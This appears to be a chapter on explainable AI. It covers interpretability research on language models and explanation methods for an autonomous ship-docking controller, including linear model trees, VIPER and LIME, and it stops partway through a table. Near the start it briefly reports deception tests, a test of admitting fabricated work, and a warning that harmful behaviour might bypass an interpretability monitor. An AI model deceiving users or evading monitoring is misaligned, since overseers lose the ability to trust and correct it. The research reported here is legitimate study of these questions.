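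Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the J-space along the way. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This swap is stronger evidence than a list of words alone, because it shows that the model used the pattern to reach its answer.

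In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another concept, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

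### How much remains unexplained

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activity, but this figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the J-space explains. According to Anthropic, removing the most active J-space contents reduced Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but Claude still wrote fluently, judged the sentiment of a text and picked facts out of a passage about as well as before. The list of words therefore explains little or nothing about those abilities.

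In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to reflect on its conduct, which cut its score on a deception test from 0.38 to 0.05, where 0 means it refused a deceptive instruction and told the user about it. They then disabled 63 word patterns related to ethics and reflection that had become more active. The score rose to only 0.23, though it should have returned to at least 0.38 if those patterns had accounted for the whole improvement. On a second test, of whether a model admits to fabricated work, disabling a similar set of patterns removed nearly all of the improvement.

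Gurnee and colleagues also describe failures of the lens. The words it lists are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and some later lists make no sense either. The basic method can identify only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough to make it automatic.

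Anthropic was studying its own models, which makes outside checks important. It invited several, including one by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation, and adds that almost no existing interpretability technique is that reliable. An accident investigator could use such a tool to decide what to test next, but would need other evidence before naming a cause.

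### Looking inside controllers

Researchers have also examined the insides of controllers. Cohan and colleagues, for example, counted the regions into which a controller divides its situations. These counts show how fine the divisions are, but not what the controller responds to in each region. Cohan and colleagues also cite earlier work on networks that play Atari games. One group mapped how such a network's situations relate to one another, and another generated the game situations in which a given action was most or least likely.

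The Jacobian lens can't be applied to the docking agent unchanged, because the lens gives its results as words and the agent's network outputs only thruster commands. Averaging the same kind of slope over many harbour positions would show how each hidden unit tends to affect the five commands. That might identify a unit that usually pushes the bow to port, but not the danger it responds to. Because the slopes differ from region to region, an average could also hide the fact that a unit pushes to port in one part of the harbour and to starboard in another.

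A sparse autoencoder needs only a record of the network's activity, so it could in principle be trained on the 400 numbers in either hidden layer. Naming the patterns it found would be harder. A researcher studying a language model reads the passages that activate a pattern, but someone studying the docking agent would have to compare sets of distances, angles and speeds, and might find no name that a seafarer would use. However, the controller is small enough that its developers can run it in simulation as often as they like, change one hidden unit at a time and see where the ship goes.

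## Deciding what has to be explained, and to whom

Even if researchers worked out what each of the docking network's 800 hidden units does, they would still have to decide what to tell a captain who asks why the ship is turning to port. A complete account would take hours, and most of it would not answer the captain's question.

### What people ask for

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, thought that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He therefore surveyed more than 250 publications in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another.

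People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller considers perhaps the most important finding. He calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. "Why did the ship turn to port?" has several possible foils, and each needs a different answer. If the captain expected a turn to starboard, the answer may be that a boat is moored on that side. If the captain expected the ship to go straight on, the answer may be that its heading was 20 degrees off.

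A contrast also makes an explanation easier to produce, because the explainer only has to find what differs between the two cases. But people often leave the foil unsaid, so a display on the bridge would have to infer it. Miller suggests using the normal course of events as the foil, since people mostly ask about things that surprise them.

People also expect only one or two causes. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the air, but a faulty seal is a better explanation because everyone already knows about the oxygen. Miller compares explanation to a conversation, in which the speaker leaves out what the listener knows and the listener can ask questions. Statistics alone seldom satisfy the listener. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most students did. Similarly, "the agent usually turns here" doesn't explain the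 turn, though it may be all a captain needs to know when there are 30 seconds to decide.

Most of this research is about people explaining particular events to each other. Miller largely left out general explanations, which a developer comparing a thousand dockings also needs. People can also prefer explanations that are less likely to be true. In an experiment Miller describes, participants tended to explain a patient's symptoms by a single disease, even when they had figures showing that a combination of diseases was more likely.

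### What the explanation is for

Researchers want explanations for different reasons. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers used the word "interpretability" for several aims: establishing grounds for trusting a model, finding clues about cause and effect, gaining assurance that the model would work in new conditions, giving a decision-maker useful information, and checking that decisions were fair.

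Even trust can mean different things. If it means confidence that a model performs well, test results could provide it without any explanation. But someone handing over control also needs to know where the model makes mistakes. They lose nothing if it fails only where people fail too, but human supervision may still be worthwhile if it fails where people would succeed.

According to Lipton, people ask for interpretability when a model's score leaves out something they care about. The docking agent was trained without harbour speed limits or wind, so a high total reward is no evidence that it can keep to the limits or handle wind. An explanation might show that the agent's commands depend heavily on the ship's sideways speed, which wind would affect. That would give the developers a reason to test the agent in a crosswind, but it would not replace the test.

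### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Suppose the docking agent pushes its bow to port 40 m from the quay, while a boat lies moored to starboard. When the developers replay the moment in simulation without the boat, the agent gives almost the same commands. When they remove the ship's sideways drift instead, the push disappears. The explanation "It is avoiding the boat" is therefore plausible but not faithful. "It pushes its bow to port when it drifts like this, whether or not anything is nearby" is faithful, but a seafarer might not believe it, because pushing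 only the bow also turns the ship. An officer who accepted the first explanation would expect the ship to go straight in when there was no boat, and might be surprised when it swung to port.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it. Checking an explanation requires testing the model, for example by removing the boat from its input. Studying the explanation more closely wouldn't help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check it that way would not need it.

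An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasons.

Miller notes that designers who want people's trust could value a convincing explanation over the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. On a ship it is also a practical issue, because an officer persuaded that all is well will not take over.

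Plausibility and faithfulness can go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that language models whose explanations scored higher for plausibility also tended to score higher for faithfulness, but the sample was small and another language model judged the plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or set of situations. An explanation of the docking agent might be faithful enough in open water but not near the berth, where the manoeuvres are more intricate.

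### Choosing an explanation for its recipient

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that whether a system is interpretable depends on who is trying to understand it. They distinguish six roles: creating the system, operating it, making decisions with its help, being affected by those decisions, having one's data used to train it, and examining it. One person can have several of these roles. An officer on the bridge may both watch the docking agent and decide whether to override it, while a control centre ashore might divide these tasks between two people. The docking agent learned in simulation, so its training used nobody's personal data.

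Knowing someone's role is not enough, though. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) points out that an auditor may want as much detail as a developer without knowing as much about machine learning. Needs also change as a project moves from design to deployment, as Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. Before choosing an explanation method, it therefore helps to write down who will receive the explanation, what they are asking, how long they have, and what they should be able to do with the answer. For the docking agent, the list might look like this:

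| Recipient | Question | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the stern swing out here and not at other berths? | Days or weeks | Change the reward, the inputs or the training |
| Officer on board | Why isn't the ship slowing down? | Seconds | Take over or let it continue |
| Operator ashore | Which of my ships needs help, and with what? | Perhaps a minute | Choose a ship and correct its course |
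| Approver | In what conditions does the agent stop docking safely? | Weeks | Approve, refuse or restrict its use |
| Accident investigator | Would the ship have stopped if its distance reading had been right? | Months | Identify a cause and recommend a change |
| Owner of a damaged boat | Why did the ship hit my boat when it had room to pass? | Weeks or months | Accept or dispute the account |

The developer needs to compare many dockings, because a fault seen in only one may be hard to distinguish from the effect of an unusual starting position. The officer needs one short answer about what is happening now. That answer may be mostly a fact about the ship, such as a thruster that isn't responding, and explaining the network's calculation would only delay it.

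An operator ashore has less information than an officer on board, who can look out of the window and feel the ship move. The simulator study in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) put each participant in charge of eight ships and gave them at least 60 seconds to act when a ship signalled for help. The operator spends part of that time finding out where the ship is and what is around it, before considering the controller's reasons.

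The approver has to judge future dockings, so even a perfect explanation of one past docking is of limited use. The approver also needs a way to say how much explanation is enough. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes standard 7001 from the engineering association IEEE, which sets measurable, testable levels of transparency. An approver can use it to assess a finished system, and a buyer or developer can use it to specify a level before the system is built. A high level would mean that people can get information about the ship, not that the ship is safe.

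The investigator has the most time and the greatest need for a faithful explanation, since a convincing but false cause could leave the real one uncorrected on other ships. The boat's owner also needs a faithful explanation, and one that can be checked. Lipton writes that people can contest a decision only if its explanation contains claims that could turn out to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they do. The owner can check a claim like "The controller measured 12 m to your boat" against a harbour camera, but would have nothing to dispute in "The controller considered all relevant safety factors".

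Recipients' interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a lender who worries that applicants will manipulate a scoring system once they understand it. After a collision, the manufacturer might likewise prefer an explanation that reveals little about the ship's design, so it is risky to let the manufacturer alone decide what the owner is told.

### Two displays for the docking agent

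Gjærum and colleagues compared two recipients of explanations, the developer and the "seafarer/operator", and designed a display for each. They describe the developer as a skilled analyst who may know little about ships, works in a simulator where nothing can get damaged, and looks for unusual situations that might expose a fault. The seafarer knows ships but has no analytical tools available, could be hurt if the controller fails, and wants to avoid unusual situations. Because the seafarer also has other instruments to watch, too much detail is a bigger danger for the seafarer than for the developer.

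The developer gets graphs that plot, for each step of a docking, the inputs, the five thruster commands, and how much each input contributed to each command. The contributions come from the linear model tree that imitates the network, so the graphs also shade the gap between the tree's commands and the network's to show when the tree imitates the network poorly. Gjærum and colleagues describe no such warning in the seafarer's display.

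The seafarer sees the ship in the harbour, with the thrusters' forces and angles drawn on it and the total force and turning moment beside them. This avoids the problem that a thruster's force and angle make sense only together. The display also reduces the network's nine inputs to four. It leaves out the contact flag and merges the rest:

- **Distance:** the distances to the berthing point along and across the ship
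- **Velocity:** forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn
- **Obstacle:** the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle
- **Heading:** the difference from the heading the ship should have at the berth

To get one number for velocity, Gjærum and colleagues add up the sizes of its three contributions to all five commands, ignoring whether each is positive or negative:

$$I^V = \sum_{a}\left(|I_a^u| + |I_a^v| + |I_a^r|\right).$$

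Here $I_a^u$, $I_a^v$ and $I_a^r$ are the contributions of forward speed $u$, sideways speed $v$ and rate of turn $r$ to command $a$. The result is quick to read, but it no longer shows whether the ship's speed made the agent brake or push harder. Adding also favours larger groups. If all eight inputs mattered equally, velocity would get 37.5% of the total and heading 12.5%, because velocity combines three inputs and heading is only one.

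Gjærum and colleagues warn that a seafarer could mistake the importance of an input for its value. "Velocity is important" means that velocity had a large effect on the commands, which can happen even when the ship is moving very slowly. Their method multiplies each input by its weight in the tree's local formula and compares the sizes of the results. Suppose the formula for one command near the quay is $0.05 \times \text{distance} - 20 \times \text{speed}$. At 10 m and 0.2 m/s, the two parts are 0.5 and −4, so speed accounts for 89% of their combined size although the ship is barely moving. Suppose the formula further out is $0.5 \times \text{distance} - 2 \times \text{speed}$. At 300 m and 3 m/s, the parts are 150 and −6, so speed accounts for only 4% although the ship is going fifteen times as fast. An officer who read the 89% as a speed warning might stop a ship that was berthing normally,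 and one who relied on the 4% might not notice that a ship was going too fast.

Showing the actual speed next to its importance would reduce this risk. But the display would still show which inputs mattered, when an officer mostly wants to know whether to take over. Gjærum and colleagues had not yet tested either display with its intended users, and recommended doing so.

### Explanations that fail in use

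An explanation can be faithful and still fail because it doesn't suit its recipient, for example by giving them too much information at once. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) expect that a supervisor couldn't take in everything at once, but that a single item might give an incomplete picture. They propose presenting the information in layers. The first layer shows what the ship is about to do, such as turn 12 degrees to starboard to give way. The supervisor can then add the analysis behind the decision, including which ships the system considers a risk, and finally the sensor data. They developed the design with navigators' advice but had not yet measured whether it improves supervision.

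An explanation can also be correct but fail to answer the user's question. Madsen and colleagues showed navigators only the route that a system proposed. When two ships approached from starboard, some navigators thought the route passed ahead of both, when it actually went behind the first ship before turning to port. The line on the chart correctly showed where the ship would go, but the navigators also wanted to know which ships the system had taken into account and which collision rules it had applied.

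Finally, an explanation can come too late. The developer's graphs show a complete docking, so they cannot help an officer while the ship is still docking, and even a simple display takes time to read.

Some of the explaining can therefore happen before the voyage. Miller expects people to need fewer explanations as they get to know a system, and warns that explaining every decision may distract them. An officer who has learned in a simulator that the docking agent pushes the bow to port when the ship drifts needs no message when it does so at the quay. A message would be more useful if the ship drifted and the agent did something else.

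## Replacing or copying the network with a model people can read

Developers can first check whether a simpler model, one that people can read directly, does the job as well as the black box. If none does, they can leave the black box in control and build a readable copy of it, as the NTNU researchers did for the docking agent. The copy explains the network only to the extent that the two behave alike.

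### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should try to build interpretable models for decisions about matters such as bail, parole and medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found:

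1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. It looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS chose it by searching for the list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

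$$\frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{all predictions}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, for example, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. There are far too many possible lists to test one by one, but CORELS can discard most of them without testing them. It found the best list for this data in under a minute.

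Short rules also make data-entry mistakes less likely. If people get 1% of the entries on a form wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences. A judge can also see at once that the three rules ignore how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and many judges may not know this.

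Two models can be equally accurate and still both be wrong too often to use in bail decisions. Experts designed COMPAS rather than training it on data, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Like the original Epic sepsis model, it is opaque because it is secret. The comparison therefore shows that three rules can be as accurate as a long questionnaire, but not that they can be as accurate as a neural network.

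Rudin has a more general reason to expect that simple models will often be good enough. Many models may fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that the larger the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model people can read. This is a conjecture, but it fits her experience. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models mattered more, because it helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions.

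She also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. Even a copy that gives the right outputs may get them from different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a copy can use race to imitate a program that never receives it. (Whether the program treats people fairly is a separate question.)

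Rudin suggests that nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require the developers of a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

### Whether the argument extends to control

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw data such as pixels and sound, where a short rule about individual pixels would make no sense. A ship that docked by camera would probably need a neural network at least to turn the images into positions and distances. Rudin sees alternatives to black boxes even for images, such as networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of known examples. These were about as accurate as the black-box networks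 they were built from, but harder to train.

The docking agent receives nine meaningful numbers, so it avoids the problem of raw data. Its task is still difficult because each command changes the situations it will face later. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for training decision trees as controllers, notes that developers therefore can't just fit a tree to a fixed set of examples. Finding the best tree is also generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem.

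*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest recent evidence on how much performance is lost when a readable controller replaces a network. The researchers made about 40,000 simple copies of trained networks, using linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks. On classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the copies almost always performed as well as the originals. On simulated robots and Atari games they performed worse on average, even though the games supplied object positions instead of pixels.

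That average includes copies of every kind and size, so a readable controller might still match the network. In the Atari games, decision trees tended to do better than the other copies, including the small neural networks. No type of model offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task. Docking, with its coupled thruster commands, is probably more like controlling the simulated robots than balancing the pole.

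Even a very short controller can take some work to read. Kohler and colleagues print one for a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It scores three actions from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$, then takes the action with the highest score:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}&\quad 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{don't push:}&\quad -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:}&\quad -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054
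\end{aligned}$$

Near the bottom of the valley, where $p$ is about −0.5, the car pushes left if it is rolling left at a fair speed and right if it is rolling right, which builds momentum. A reader can work this out from the nine numbers but is unlikely to see it at a glance.

### Building a linear model tree

The NTNU researchers chose a linear model tree, which has a formula in each leaf (the end of a branch). The made-up controller with two hidden units shows why. Its thrust follows three linear rules, so a linear model tree can copy it exactly by checking whether the ship is within 10 m of the berth and, if not, whether it is within 50 m. Between those distances, the thrust rises from 0 to 40, and an ordinary decision tree, with a fixed number in each leaf, would need 20 leaves to stay within 1 unit of the right value.

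To copy the docking network, Gjærum and colleagues recorded its inputs and commands in many situations and let a program sort the records into groups. The program starts with a single group. It tries splitting the group on each input $f$ at a series of thresholds $t$, fits a linear formula to the records on each side, and keeps the split that brings the formulas closest to the network's commands:

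$$(f, t) = \arg\min_{f,\,t}\; \big[L(x_f \le t) + L(x_f > t)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the mean squared difference between the formula's commands and the network's on one side of the split. The program then splits the resulting groups in the same way until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves or no remaining split would both reduce the error and leave enough records on each side. Because the limit is on the number of leaves, not the depth, the tree can have many splits where the agent's behaviour is intricate and few where it is simple.

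This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never revises earlier ones. If an excellent split only becomes possible after a poor one, the program won't find it. The researchers therefore randomly varied the thresholds and the choice of the next group by up to 2%, so that repeated runs would produce different trees to choose from.

Each split also tests only one input, while many of the network's boundaries depend on several, such as the line where the distance in metres is fifty times the speed. A tree can only approximate a slanting line like this with a staircase of splits on distance and speed. Splits that combine inputs would fit better, but they would take longer to find and be harder to read.

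The researchers built one tree with five formulas in each leaf, one for each of the network's commands, because this was quicker and simpler than building five trees. A single tree also keeps a thruster's force and angle together, since neither means much without the other.

The first tree was very sensitive to the records used to build it. To improve those records, the researchers let the tree steer the simulated ship, added records from the attempts that failed, and built a new tree. They repeated this for ten rounds, and the ninth produced the best tree.

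Gjærum and colleagues later found a simpler solution by fixing the order in which the program considers the inputs. It first splits on the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then on the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, and finally on the ship's speeds. This made the extra rounds of data collection unnecessary and cut the time to build a tree of 50 leaves from 171 to 118 seconds. It also puts similar situations close together in the tree, which helps developers find the relevant part. The researchers chose this order to resemble the logic of ship guidance systems, and they recommend trying others. In the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, Gjærum (2023) also concludes that using knowledge of the task made the trees more accurate and faster to build.

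### How closely the trees match the network

The table gives the average error for the most and least accurate of the five commands, as a percentage of the command's full range.

| Tree | Leaves | Most questions to reach a leaf | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 681 | 15 | 7.6–9.3% |
| Later tree, inputs in any order | 467 | 16 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Small tree, fixed order | 100 | 11 | 1.8–2.7% |
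| Large tree, fixed order | 312 | 12 | 1.3–2.2% |

Comparing the trees with 467 and 312 leaves is the fairest test of the fixed order, because the researchers evaluated them together. The 312-leaf tree, which uses the fixed order, is a third smaller and has much lower errors. Restricting the search can improve the result because a greedy program with a free choice can easily take a split that helps immediately but makes later splits less effective.

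Averages can hide large errors, though. For the first stern thruster, the 312-leaf tree is off by 3.6 kN on average, and the standard deviation of its error is 7.8 kN. If the errors followed a normal curve around zero, the standard deviation would be about 1.25 times the average error. For all five commands it is more than twice the average error, which suggests that the tree is usually very close to the network but occasionally far off. An explanation given when the tree is far off would look like any other unless the display also showed the difference between the tree's output and the network's.

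The researchers also let the trees steer the ship. The first tree failed to dock about 3% more often than the network. When only the tree failed, the two usually followed similar paths until near the end, so the researchers still considered the tree's explanations useful. The two differed most when the network failed, so the researchers suggest that a growing gap might serve as an alarm. For the later trees, they compared individual dockings and gave no overall failure rate.

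None of the trees is small enough for a person to follow as a whole. Each leaf of the 312-leaf tree has five formulas, each with eight weights and a constant, for a total of 14,040 numbers. These would fill 28 pages, compared with 333 for the network. Tracing a single decision is much easier, since it takes at most twelve yes-or-no questions and five short formulas. The tree is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know what happened at one moment of a docking than to an approver who wants to know everything the controller might do.

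Pruning a finished tree, or cutting off some of its branches, might make it easier to read. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, found that pruning a related type of tree also brought its predictions closer to the network's. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses pruning to make trees copied from trained controllers easier to follow.

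### Turning a leaf into an explanation

To explain a command, the program finds the leaf that matches the ship's situation and compares the terms of its formula. The importance of input $f$ is

$$I_f = \frac{w_f x_f}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|},$$

where $x_f$ is the input's value and $w_f$ its weight. Suppose a leaf sets a thruster's force in kilonewtons to $0.8x - 30u + 5$, where $x$ is the distance to the berth in metres and $u$ the forward speed in metres per second. At 20 m and 0.4 m/s, the force is $16 - 12 + 5 = 9$ kN. The importance of distance is $16/28 = +0.57$ and that of speed is $-12/28 = -0.43$, so distance made the thruster push harder and speed made it push less. The calculation leaves out the constant, although 5 kN is more than half of the resulting force.

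If the ship is still moving at 0.4 m/s when $x$ reaches 0, the force is −7 kN. The importance of distance is then 0 and that of speed is −1. Yet the weight of distance is still 0.8, so a ship 5 m further out would get 4 kN more thrust. The command can therefore still respond to an input whose importance is zero.

The result also depends on where the developers put the zero point. If they measured distance from a point 20 m short of the berth, the formula would become $0.8x' - 30u + 21$. It would give the same forces, but distance would have no importance at 20 m, where it previously had the most. Methods based on Shapley values compare each input with a chosen reference instead of zero, which at least makes the choice explicit.

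This problem affects one of the results for the docking agent. Once the ship had reached the berth, the first tree ranked the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle as most important. Gjærum and colleagues considered this correct, because these inputs were still changing while the ship's position hardly changed. But at the berth the distances to the berthing point are close to zero, so the formula would give them almost no importance however strongly the network responded to them. To find out how strongly it responded, the researchers would have to move the ship slightly and see whether the commands changed.

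The importances also don't reflect the questions that led to the leaf. Suppose the tree uses a leaf only when an obstacle is less than 15 m away, and that leaf's formula contains only speed and heading. The obstacle gets an importance of zero, even though it is the reason the formula applies. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge the problem but warn against simply adding the questions to the explanation, because trees can contain questions that make no difference to the answer.

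Some leaves give no explanation because the best formula for their group of situations is a constant. Every weight is then zero, so there are no contributions to compare. This may happen when a thruster is at its limit, such as full power, because the network's output is nearly flat there, and an officer might then get no explanation.

Even a tree with low errors may use the inputs differently from the network. Close to the berth, the distance to the quay and the distance to the berthing point shrink together, so the network might respond to one while the tree uses the other. Similarly, the copy of COMPAS could use race in place of age and criminal history.

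### Letting the tree steer

A tree that docked the ship as well as the network does could replace it. Gjærum and colleagues see this as an advantage because the importances would then be certain to be correct. The importances would at least describe the controller itself rather than a copy, but they would still leave out the constants and the questions that led to each leaf. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, an NTNU thesis, also suggests that trees could replace the networks if an expert is satisfied with how the trees behave.

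Decision trees have controlled simple systems for years. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that trains a tree to copy a neural network. In each round, the current tree controls the system, the network supplies the right action for every situation that comes up, and the program builds a new tree from all the examples so far. The tree therefore also learns to recover from its own mistakes, which the network might never make.

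VIPER also concentrates on the situations where a mistake would cost most. It selects each situation $s$ in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the teacher can expect from there and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it first takes action $a$. Suppose a ship in open water can expect a reward of 500, and 498 even after the worst possible command. Its weight is 2. If a ship beside the quay can also expect 500 but the worst command leads to −600, its weight is 1,100, so the program selects this situation 550 times as often.

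For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves) that won every point. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. The tree's inputs were numbers such as the ball's position and speed, not the image on the screen.

Trees are also easier to check than networks. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in 50 games. They then used a program that solves logical formulas to search for any starting position from which the tree could lose. The program found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding one question to the top of the tree, and the program proved within five seconds that the new tree never loses. The original network did not lose from that position, but they had no way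 of knowing whether it would lose from another.

A second test was to balance a pole on a cart. Both the network and the tree copied from it got perfect scores, which only required keeping the pole from falling. Neither was stable in the engineering sense of always bringing the pole back upright after a small disturbance. The researchers therefore replaced the network with a conventional controller as the teacher and extracted a tree with one question and two linear formulas. Using a close approximation of the cart's physics, they proved that this tree was stable near the upright position.

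The advantage largely disappeared on a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot. The tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of only 4%, but it needed 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read from beginning to end.

Copying may be part of the problem. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that copied trees perform poorly when the network's strategy is hard to express as a tree. There are many ways to dock a ship, and some may be much easier to describe than the one the network learned. By Rudin's reasoning, training a tree from the start might produce a simpler strategy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees did not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

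*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents such a method, SYMPOL, which trains the tree itself by reinforcement learning. Some earlier methods trained a "soft" tree that blends its branches, then converted it into an ordinary tree that people could read, but the conversion could make it perform much worse. In tests in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL scored the maximum of 500 at balancing a pole, while a converted tree scored 11. On a simulated lunar landing, which resembles docking more closely, SYMPOL scored −85 and the converted tree −396. Both scores are well below the 200 points normally required for a successful landing.

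Trees can also control a machine less smoothly than a network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree with a fixed force in each leaf, which keeps a pole from falling but can't hold it still. The pole swings slightly as the force keeps changing direction. On a ship, the thrusters would keep reversing at the berth. Linear formulas reduce the problem because the commands change smoothly within a leaf, but the docking trees still sometimes changed their commands abruptly when the ship moved from one leaf to the next. Such a jump affects only the explanation on the screen while the network is steering, but it would reach the thrusters if the tree were steering.

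## Calculating which inputs drove a decision

The importances the NTNU researchers read from their tree are an example of feature attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each input contributed to one output. Other methods calculate attributions from the network itself instead of from a copy. The best known are LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and, for camera images, Grad-CAM. These methods can give different numbers for the same decision because they measure different things. The differences are easiest to see with a controller simple enough to understand without any of these methods.

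Suppose a ship slows down by reversing its thrusters, and its controller sets the reverse thrust in kilonewtons to

$$f = 10 + 10d + 30u + 20du.$$

Here $d$ is the ship's nearness to the quay, from 0 at the harbour entrance to 1 at the quay, and $u$ is its speed, from 0 when stationary to 1 at full speed. The last term adds thrust only when the ship is both close and moving.

| | Stationary ($u=0$) | Full speed ($u=1$) |
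|---|---|---|
| Harbour entrance ($d=0$) | 10 kN | 40 kN |
| At the quay ($d=1$) | 20 kN | 70 kN |

The ship has arrived at the quay at full speed, and the controller orders 70 kN. An investigator wants to know how much of that force was due to the ship's nearness to the quay and how much to its speed.

### LIME: fitting a line around one decision

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the reasoning that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may be almost linear close to any one situation. For the thrust controller, LIME would work like this:

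1. Generate a few thousand random variations of the situation, each with its own $d$ and $u$.
2. Run the controller on each variation and record the thrust.
3. Give each variation a weight that is larger the closer it is to the real situation.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results and report its slopes.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

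where $x$ is the real situation, $z$ is a variation and $D$ is the distance between them. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated formulas, in practice by limiting how many inputs $g$ may use.

The most important setting is $\sigma$, the width of the neighbourhood. If it is very small, only variations almost identical to the real situation count, and LIME gives a slope of 30 for nearness and 50 for speed. These are the slopes of $f$ itself at that point. If the ship were slower by a tenth of full speed, for example, the thrust would be 5 kN lower. A larger $\sigma$ brings in slower ships and ships further out, for which the combined term matters less, so both slopes fall. If LIME draws its variations evenly from all possible values of $d$ and $u$, the slopes are:

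| Width $\sigma$ | Nearness | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 30 | 50 |
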